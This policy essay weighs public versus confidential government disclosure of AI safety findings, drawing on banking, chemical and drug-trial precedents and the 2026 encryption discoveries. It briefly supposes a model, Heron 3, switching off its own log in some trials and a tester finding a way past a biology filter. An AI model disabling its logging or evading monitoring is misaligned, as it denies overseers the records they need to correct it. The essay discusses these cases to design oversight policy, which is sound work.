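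Regulators worried about publishing the results of the first bank stress tests in the spring of 2009. They gave the results to the banks privately and planned to release them about ten days later. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public?*, saw a small chance that bad results would start a run on a bank, but favoured releasing them because they were more likely to make markets better informed. In May the regulators announced that ten of the 19 banks needed a total of about $75 billion in new capital, and no run followed.

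Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino later compared the banks' share prices around the announcements with what wider market movements would predict. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and the banks with unexpectedly large gaps lost the most value. Investors therefore learned mainly how large the gaps were, which a pass or fail result would not have shown.

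Publishing can also do harm. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) review the theory in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* and consider the effect on banks that share risks. Suppose that one of ten banks will lose $10 billion and nobody knows which. All ten might agree to pay $1 billion each to whichever bank suffers the loss. If a published test identifies that bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to join, and the bank may fail.

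Goldstein and Sapra describe other drawbacks of publication. Banks may change their behaviour to suit the test, investors may overreact to bad news, and traders may do less research of their own, which deprives supervisors of the information they get from market prices. Even so, Goldstein and Sapra conclude that publication does more good than harm because it makes the financial system more stable. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they recommend publishing detailed figures on each bank's exposures while keeping the test models secret, so that banks can't tailor their behaviour to the test. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their test questions about weapons private while publishing the scores.

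Publication also affects regulators. A 1989 law made them publish their enforcement orders against banks, which they had generally kept private. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) compared orders from before and after the change and found that regulators began to issue more orders and intervene sooner. The orders also became more complex and contained more boilerplate. Banks that received orders lost uninsured deposits (those above the government guarantee), and failures came faster even though the banks' capital and asset quality improved.

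The law took effect during a banking crisis, which could explain some of this. But the results held up in checks for the crisis, and they were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity was part of the cause. Kleymenova and Tomy report in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that the lost deposits mostly went to neighbouring banks and returned in the years after the order ended. Research on the US securities regulator reached a similar conclusion. After the regulator made its oversight actions public in 2004, investors received better information at practically no cost, according to the business school IESE.

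Confidentiality also has a drawback. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a theoretical paper from the Philadelphia Fed, argues that supervisors can get bankers to tell the truth only by being lenient about what they admit. It predicts that publishing results works best when the supervisor's own model is relatively inaccurate. AI regulators are surely in that position today, but the theory depends on how lenders price a bank's debt and may not apply to AI.

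Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the blogger bankregblog, notes that the Federal Reserve also blamed a shift in supervisory policy that impeded effective supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors could see its large unrealised losses on bonds in its published accounts, but not the warnings. Publishing the warnings might have led to earlier repairs or an earlier run, and Kleymenova and Tomy's results suggest that both were possible.

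The main reason for secrecy in banking is to prevent runs, which can destroy a bank that could otherwise have survived. That reason applies only weakly to AI, because a developer that loses customers still has the same model with the same safeguards. AI developers have a different reason for secrecy, which is that a detailed account of a weak filter can help someone get past it. The Federal Reserve also applies a common scenario to every bank it tests, so investors can compare the results. Readers of AI model reports usually can't make such comparisons.

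### Chemicals

Since 1987, large US manufacturing plants have had to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% in the programme's early years, which an EPA research summary calls an "apparent success". Economists have since argued about how much of the fall was real and how much of it the inventory caused.

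Plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and a plant releases a tenth of what it uses. If the plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its real releases fall by only 60 pounds, from 1,050 to 990, but its reported releases fall to zero. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, describe a study of this effect using records from a Massachusetts programme. Up to 40% of the fall in the state's reported releases may have come from plants dropping below the threshold. If the same were true nationally, a reported fall of 45% could have been a real fall of as little as 27%. The effect could also put a plant in the wrong quarter of a pollution ranking 45% of the time.

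Other rules account for some of the real reductions. Bui linked the inventory to census data on oil refineries and used differences between states' toxics regulations, as well as rules on other pollutants, to separate the causes. She found that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median house prices in affected areas fell by 2–3% when power plants and other industries joined the inventory in 1998. Home buyers therefore responded to the information, but the price drop does not show that any plant became cleaner because of it.

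In the 1990s, 14 states went further and required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it, without setting limits on pollution. Stavins and Miller's project studied just over 31,000 plants and found that those under the planning laws cut their releases by more than other plants and took more steps to reduce pollution at source. This is some of the most relevant evidence for AI safety frameworks, which also make companies write their own rules. The researchers' model suggests that such laws are most cost-effective where companies differ widely, risks are hard to measure and regulators know little, all of which is true of AI. But AI developers lack a measure as simple as pounds of chemicals for checking whether a plan is working.

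A second chemical programme is a direct precedent for giving the public and officials different versions of a safety report. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals must file plans that include a worst-case scenario, estimating how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach. The EPA proposed putting these scenarios on the internet until the FBI and other security experts objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets, according to *The Clean Air Act's Federal Terrorist Assistance Program* (1999), a critical account by CEI, a free-market advocacy group.

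Congress responded in August 1999 by barring officials from releasing those sections and ordering two assessments, one of the security risk and the other of the benefits of public access. The government found that public access would give companies a reason to prevent accidents, but that a searchable online database would make deliberate attacks more likely. The rule that followed is summarised in EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). It created several levels of access:

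- Anyone could read most of a plant's plan online, without the details most useful for choosing a target.
- Anyone could submit an address and learn whether it might lie within reach of an accident.
- At one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, a visitor with photo identification could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near home or work. Visitors could take handwritten notes but not copies.
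- Local emergency planners could show residents the scenarios for plants in their area.

About 15,000 plants had filed plans when EPA and Department of Justice officials proposed the rule. At the limit of ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read them all, but a neighbour could read the plan for a nearby plant in an afternoon. The address service was a clever compromise because it told most residents what they wanted to know without revealing the scenario. The government's assessment had found that people respond more to information already interpreted for them.

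In April 2025 the EPA narrowed public access by taking down an online tool that covered nearly 12,000 plants, including their safety records and the chemicals they handled. Industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. The agency reportedly moved the data to a reading room (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, *US fire and explosion safety rules face rollback under Trump EPA*). EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objects that the EPA hasn't supported its claim that security requires the limits. Congress had required a published assessment before the 2000 rule determined who could see which information. A tiered system for AI would need a similar check on later changes, or officials could gradually restrict material that poses little danger.

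Reading rooms would protect AI secrets poorly. The ten-plant limit works because an attacker comparing targets needs thousands of records, while a resident needs only a few. Someone trying to misuse an AI model might need only one page describing a way past its safeguards, which a visitor could copy by hand. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI model also has no nearby residents with a special claim to see the details.

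### Medicine

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failures. Doctors mostly learn about the drug from medical journals, which for decades printed only what companies and researchers chose to submit and editors chose to accept. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with any journal articles about the same trials.

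| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The researchers couldn't tell how often companies and authors had withheld results and how often editors had rejected them.

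The FDA's full record let outsiders count what was missing from the journals, but it did not by itself stop doctors from getting the wrong impression.

Publication has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update under the same title, covering 30 trials of newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in line with the FDA's view. So were seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with only three of the 36 negative or questionable trials of the older drugs (8%). The newer trials came after journals and lawmakers began requiring researchers to register trials in a public database, often before the first patient enrolled. Registration probably helped, but 30 trials are too few to separate its effect from other changes.

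Companies and universities have often ignored the duty to post clinical trial results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that results from 4,209 trials were due on the US government's public registry under a 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results for only 41% of these trials within the one-year deadline, and for 64% overall. The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason for the poor compliance. They could name the late sponsors because the registry listed the trials.

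Registration would also address selective reporting in AI. If Heron's developer had registered its three virology runs before starting them, it could not have published the 38% and quietly dropped the 44% and the 46%. But AI testing is harder to register than a drug trial, because engineers run thousands of small tests and change them as they learn, while a drug trial follows a fixed plan for months or years. A registry could cover only the final tests that decide a release. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug until it has the data, but a US AI developer needs no such approval. Publishing some records of a weapons test might help someone cause harm, which is not a risk with a failed antidepressant trial.

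### Which information did more good in public

The evidence for publication is clearest where outsiders could compare results. The 2009 stress tests showed investors how much more capital each bank needed, and a complete list of antidepressant trials revealed those that journals had not published. The inventory of toxic releases probably helped reduce pollution, but its reporting thresholds made the improvement look larger than it was. In each case, the useful information was a number or a complete list that the company couldn't choose.

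Confidential channels were best at collecting admissions of mistakes. Pilots send NASA thousands of reports of their own mistakes each month, and many would probably stay silent if the FAA could punish them for what they wrote. Worst-case chemical scenarios are the best example of information that needs restricting because an attacker could use it. The evidence for keeping bank examinations secret is weaker because it is mainly regulators' own account of how bankers would react to disclosure.

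In medicine, the same trials were reported both publicly and confidentially to the FDA. Researchers found the gaps in the public record only because they got access to the FDA's reviews and could compare the two. Outside researchers have no similar way to see the filings on internal use that AI developers submit to California.

Collecting information in confidence did not ensure that officials acted on it. The FAA had years of reports and radar data before the Washington collision, and the Federal Reserve had warnings in writing about Silicon Valley Bank. Of the studies described here, only those on bank orders directly tested whether publicity changes what regulators do. They found that regulators acted sooner and more often when the public could see their decisions, but that publicity did some harm to the banks named.

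## The case for disclosure to government bodies, and the case against

Given the failures in aviation and banking, anyone who argues for telling officials more about AI has to show what the officials would do with the information.

### The argument in steps

Suppose a tester finds a sequence of requests that gets past Heron 2's biology filter. Anyone with the sequence can use the model without its main safeguard. Publishing it would help attackers, and a company that had to publish every such discovery might stop looking for them. But if health officials knew about it, they could warn laboratories that sell the relevant materials, and a regulator could ask other developers whether their filters have the same gap. So the company should tell the health officials and the regulator, and keep the sequence from everyone else until it has fixed the filter.

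The argument for disclosure to government holds only if some official can act on the information. Otherwise, filing it just creates another copy that could be stolen.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of this idea, called differential disclosure. Under this plan, a developer would tell only the government how it builds its models, including its training data, methods and planned training runs. It would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with the government, other developers and independent experts. An incident report would describe the dangerous use but not the model's design or training. A developer could also limit a disclosure to certain parts of government, for example by sending evidence of a dangerous biological ability only to a biosecurity agency.

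Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would discourage them from taking information without giving any. The plan would remove a company's name from some reports before rivals saw them, though trusted officials would still know which company had filed them. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the coauthors also worked, so the proposal came partly from a company that would have to file these reports.

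California's confidential channel excludes other developers and independent experts, even though they are often best able to fix a shared weakness or judge how serious it is.

### Combining reports from rivals

Officials who receive reports from several companies can learn things that none of the companies knows. Suppose Heron's developer finds 10 serious flaws in a widely used program and a rival finds 8. An office with both lists sees that they have 4 flaws in common. The rival found 4 of the 10 flaws on the first list, which suggests that it finds about 40% of the flaws that exist. If its 8 flaws are 40% of the total, then:

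estimated total = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

The two companies have found 14 different flaws between them, and based on how many they both found, about six remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. For AI, this estimate is probably too low, because companies with similar models tend to find the same flaws. If rival companies keep finding the same flaws, a hostile government with a good model will probably find them too.

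An industry body or a neutral agency like NASA could also compare lists if the companies trusted it, although supporters sometimes argue that only a government can. A government's advantage is that it can require every company to take part, and its intelligence agencies may know what foreign laboratories are working on.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. Similar reports from three competitors were much harder to dismiss than a single company's report, which might have been a fluke or a boast.

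### The cryptography findings

In a joint public statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

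Officials acted on the reports. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. It also gave them guidance on encryption methods to find and remove (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

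Secrecy mainly gave users time to replace the algorithm. A software maker can often send out a fix for a flawed program within weeks, but when the flaw is in the mathematics, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Britain's cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, wants organisations to have moved their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. If the companies had named the algorithm, hostile governments would have known where to direct their own mathematicians and models. But secrecy can't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded and plans to decrypt later.

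### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains how outsiders can check such results. Anyone with the code can run the HAWK attack for a few hours and see whether it recovers keys. For the AES result, which is subtler, a machine-checked proof would help, but an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem was stated correctly.

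The official messages about the December findings were confusing. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the three agencies together found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true, though officials did not explain how. An attack that only a rich government could afford might endanger military secrets that must be kept for decades, but not anyone's bank account.

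*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the severity of the threat while cryptocurrencies plunged. A US official told the public that "people don't need to hoard food". Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on some of the newer post-quantum cryptography that week, and independent cryptographers were able to read it and explain that it wasn't practical.

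The closest thing to an outside check on the secret findings came from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. His opinion is useful, but his agency works closely with the NSA and depends on it for information.

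A small panel of outside cryptographers with security clearances could have read the full findings and published a page on how serious the weaknesses were, roughly what an attack would cost and which kinds of data were at risk. In an appendix, Kolt and colleagues list what independent experts should see, including evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems.

### The reported request to pause

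Besides wanting information, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their work on cryptography (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei wrote that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

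On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

The best-known argument against a pause comes from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer cooperation between companies, security agencies and researchers, and careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that a mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that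 sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

History mostly supports her. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it sixteen years later, in 1990. Clifford Cocks, who worked for British intelligence, invented what became the RSA encryption system in 1973, and three researchers at MIT independently published it four years later, in 1977. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other.

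Some invented numbers show what a pause might achieve. Suppose a hostile government has a 30% chance each year of obtaining the method, either by finding it or by stealing it from an American company. The chance that it succeeds within four years is:

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76, or 76%

If half the annual risk came from theft, and a pause removed that half, the chance that the attacker gets there first within four years would fall to about 48% (1 − 0.85^4). Replacing the weak cryptography within one year, with no pause, would reduce it to 30%. On these assumptions, a pause helps, but less than fast replacement does. A pause also can't protect results that the companies already have, so they would need better security anyway.

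Even if the NSA was right to worry, a private request is a poor way to control research. It sets no public time limit, and a company that thinks the request is mistaken can't appeal. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from being the only agency to know about a weakness. Companies should tell the NSA about weaknesses they discover, but the NSA shouldn't decide alone who may study them.

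### Whose interests officials serve

Critics of confidential disclosure worry that regulators will adopt the companies' views. Officials rely on the companies for information and may hope to work for them later. The government based its reassurance of 2 December on an assessment made "in consultation with these technology companies". Consulting them was sensible, since they knew most about the findings, but the public can't tell how much of the judgment was the companies' own.

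Ending confidential reports wouldn't solve this, because officials would then depend even more on what companies chose to publish. But secrecy makes capture harder to notice. An inspector from outside the agency could read a sample of the filings each year and check whether officials had asked the obvious questions. Officials could also be required to wait a year or two before joining a company whose filings they had read.

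A government may also use what it learns for political ends. The Commerce Department raised this suspicion by publishing no evidence for the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. An administration could also overlook a problem at a company it likes.

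The law can reduce this danger by barring officials from using a safety filing in unrelated matters, such as contract disputes, and by requiring written reasons that a court can review. H.R. 9477 goes too far by barring governments from using incident reports to regulate the company. No clause will fully restrain an administration determined to punish a company. That risk is probably the most serious objection to government disclosure in the United States today, and it is a good reason to let an independent overseer see the filings too.

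### Skill, security and the will to act

Many government bodies that receive disclosures can't evaluate them. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. That may underrate CAISI, which has completed dozens of evaluations, but few people in government can do this work. Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that building this expertise would take significant time and talent.

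One suggested remedy is to send different information to different agencies. A report on encryption should go to an agency with encryption experts, such as the NSA, and a report on viruses to one with virologists. The office that receives the filings would then need only enough knowledge to recognise a serious problem and send it to the right specialists, so it would be much easier to staff. Developers could help pay for the office, as they will in New York.

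A collection of secrets will also attract thieves, and even skilled agencies lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. In November 2026 someone hacked an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to a headline on Nextgov.

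The risk of a serious breach grows quickly with the number of offices that hold a copy. If 30 states opted in to the FRONTIER Act's reports, 31 offices would hold each summary. If each office had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 80% (1 − 0.95^31). Breaches would not be independent if offices shared software or staff habits, so the true figure could differ, but fewer copies would still mean less risk.

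Officials can store less. For the most dangerous details, an official could read the document on the company's premises or in a classified facility and keep only a note of what it showed. The company would still hold its own copy, which a spy could steal.

Officials may also read a warning and do nothing, as regulators did before the 2025 collision near Washington. In the encryption case officials acted, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, but the private conversations had begun in the summer. Because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries, outsiders can't tell whether officials spent those months checking the findings or delaying unnecessarily.

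It would help to require the office to acknowledge a serious filing within a few days, and to decide within a month what it will do and record why. An overseer could then look for unanswered filings. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after about 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed it. A similar rule for AI could let a company issue a general warning once an official deadline had passed, without revealing the method.

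### What the public could lose

Confidential disclosure keeps evidence from scientists. A handful of officials might misjudge an attack's cost or miss an obvious flaw in a test, and nobody else could correct them. For most model evaluations, including Heron 2's virology test, this is a strong reason to publish. For the few results that would help an attacker, independent experts could read the full version under a duty of secrecy, as METR did with the passages that Anthropic redacted. That is still worse than open science, because a few selected reviewers will miss things that a much larger group would find.

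Companies may treat a private report as a substitute for a public one, as California's legislators did with assessments of internal use. A company can tell customers that it has "fully briefed the government", which sounds reassuring but gives them no information. The law should state that a confidential filing never satisfies a duty to publish, and that a company that files a detail privately must still publish whatever it safely can on the same subject. Officials could easily enforce this because they would have both versions.

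### Which governments to tell

AI companies sell their models worldwide, and the encryption they tested protects people in every country. American companies told the American government first, Britain then heard through intelligence channels, and most of the world learned from the announcement on 2 December. A bank in Brazil may use the same algorithm as a bank in Ohio, but Brazil's regulators had no obvious way to ask for details.

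Telling every government at once would probably be worse. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some governments would use the method to spy. The company could instead give the method only to the government best placed to check it, usually its home government, and to a few allied agencies with the skill to confirm the result. It could then send every government the same advice on what to replace, on the same day. If a model already on sale has a dangerous ability, the company should also tell regulators in each country where it sells the model what the ability is and which safeguards apply, because they may have to restrict the product.

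Countries outside the small group would still have to trust the ones inside it, because an agency that knows about a weakness can exploit it against them before they replace the algorithm. An agreed deadline for the general warning would limit that advantage.

### Conditions for a receiving body

The objections suggest seven conditions that a body should meet before companies trust it with such information:

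1. A law names the body and sets out what companies must send it.
2. Its staff understand the reports, or can quickly reach people in government who do.
3. It can protect the documents from foreign intelligence services as well as ordinary thieves.
4. It can respond by demanding more evidence, ordering a fix or stopping a release.
5. The law limits what else the government may do with the information.
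6. Someone outside the body can read the filings and check how officials handled them.
7. It must regularly publish a summary of what it received and what it did.

Kolt and colleagues asked for some of these conditions in 2024. They wanted government recipients to have information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The last three conditions above help protect that independence, which is hard to measure directly.

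| Condition | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | CAISI | NSA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Yes | From January 2027 | Voluntary agreements | Executive order; voluntary for companies | Yes |
| Expertise | Has a cybersecurity centre; little record on AI | Strong in finance; new to frontier AI | Good at testing models | Excellent on hacking and codes; narrow | Has safety specialists; short record |
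| Security | Need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries | Used to confidential bank records | Can use classified facilities | Strong, with serious past leaks | Legal duty of secrecy |
| Power to act | Weak; the attorney general can seek fines | Can write rules; the attorney general can seek fines | None of its own | Strong over classified networks; informal over companies | Can demand evidence, fine companies and have models withdrawn |
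| Limits on use | Few beyond secrecy | Few beyond secrecy | Depend on each agreement | Ordered in June; full terms unpublished | Secrecy rules; can use filings for enforcement |
| Outside oversight | Legislature receives incident summaries | Too early to judge | Congress, with no special process | Congressional intelligence committees, mostly in secret | EU courts and Parliament |
| Duty to publish summaries | Incidents only | Annual reports planned | No | No | No |

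None of the five meets every condition. The EU AI Office comes closest on paper because it has both a legal mandate and real power, but the encryption findings came from unreleased models, and Europe's reporting rules mostly begin when a company brings a model to market. California's office has a clear mandate but could do little with such a report except pass it on. New York's department has long experience of examining reluctant companies, which may prove useful.

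The NSA and CAISI have the skills that the state offices lack, and the NSA has also set up a Super Intelligence Security Center. But no law requires companies to report to either of them, and neither has to tell the public what it did with the information it received. Giving the NSA more legal power would solve the reporting problem but make the lack of public accountability worse.

Under a better arrangement, a civilian office with a legal mandate would receive the filings and send the technical parts to specialists. The NSA would examine an encryption attack, and health agencies would examine a biological one. The civilian office would still decide what to do, so the agency that might want to exploit a weakness wouldn't also decide how long to hide it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could fill this role if Congress gave the office enough staff, an outside overseer and a duty to publish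 summaries of all its filings, not only of incidents.

### What to publish and what to file

A developer also needs a rule for deciding where each piece of information goes. It could ask these questions about each item, in order:

1. Would publishing the whole item help someone cause harm, or give a competitor a valuable method? If not, publish it.
2. If it would, can the company remove the dangerous or valuable detail and still publish something useful? If so, publish that part.
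3. Can a particular official use the removed detail to reduce the danger? If so, file it with that official. If not, the company should keep the detail and record that it exists.
4. When will the reason for secrecy end? The company should write down a date or event, and publish the detail then unless an official outside the receiving body agrees to an extension.

An item goes through both channels when the company can safely publish the main finding but officials need more. A company's embarrassment never counts as a reason for secrecy. The rule gives these results for six items, most of them from Heron's invented developer:

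| Item | Channel | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2's virology score | Public | The score, threshold, margin of error and human baseline | The same report |
| A weaker promise in the safety framework | Public | The old and new wording, with reasons | The same document |
| A planned training run for Heron 3 | Confidential | Nothing until release | Expected size, start date and security plans |
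| A working way past the biology filter | Confidential until fixed | Afterwards, a general description and the date of the fix | The method, at once |
| Heron 3 switching off its log | Both | The count of 6 in 200 trials, at release or within six months | The count and the records of each attempt, within days |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Both | A warning, its rough severity and what to use instead | The algorithm and the method |

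Developers keep a training run confidential mainly for commercial reasons. Officials need to know about it early so that they can prepare tests, but customers don't, because they can't use the model yet. A gap in a safety filter is a harder case, because even a vague public announcement would encourage people to look for it. The developer should privately give the details to other developers as well as to government, since other developers' filters may fail in the same way.

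The rule goes further than California's law for Heron 3, because the six-month limit stops a company from hiding a worrying result indefinitely by using the model only internally. The count would not help an attacker, but the detailed records might show someone how to make a model evade monitoring.

Encryption is the hardest item to give an end date. Some machines never get updated, so waiting until every old system has gone would mean never publishing. The end of 2030, Britain's target for its most important systems, is a reasonable starting point, with earlier publication if someone else finds the weakness first. Without a date, secrecy tends to continue out of habit. IBM confirmed its 1974 discovery only in 1994, four years after Biham and Shamir had published the method.
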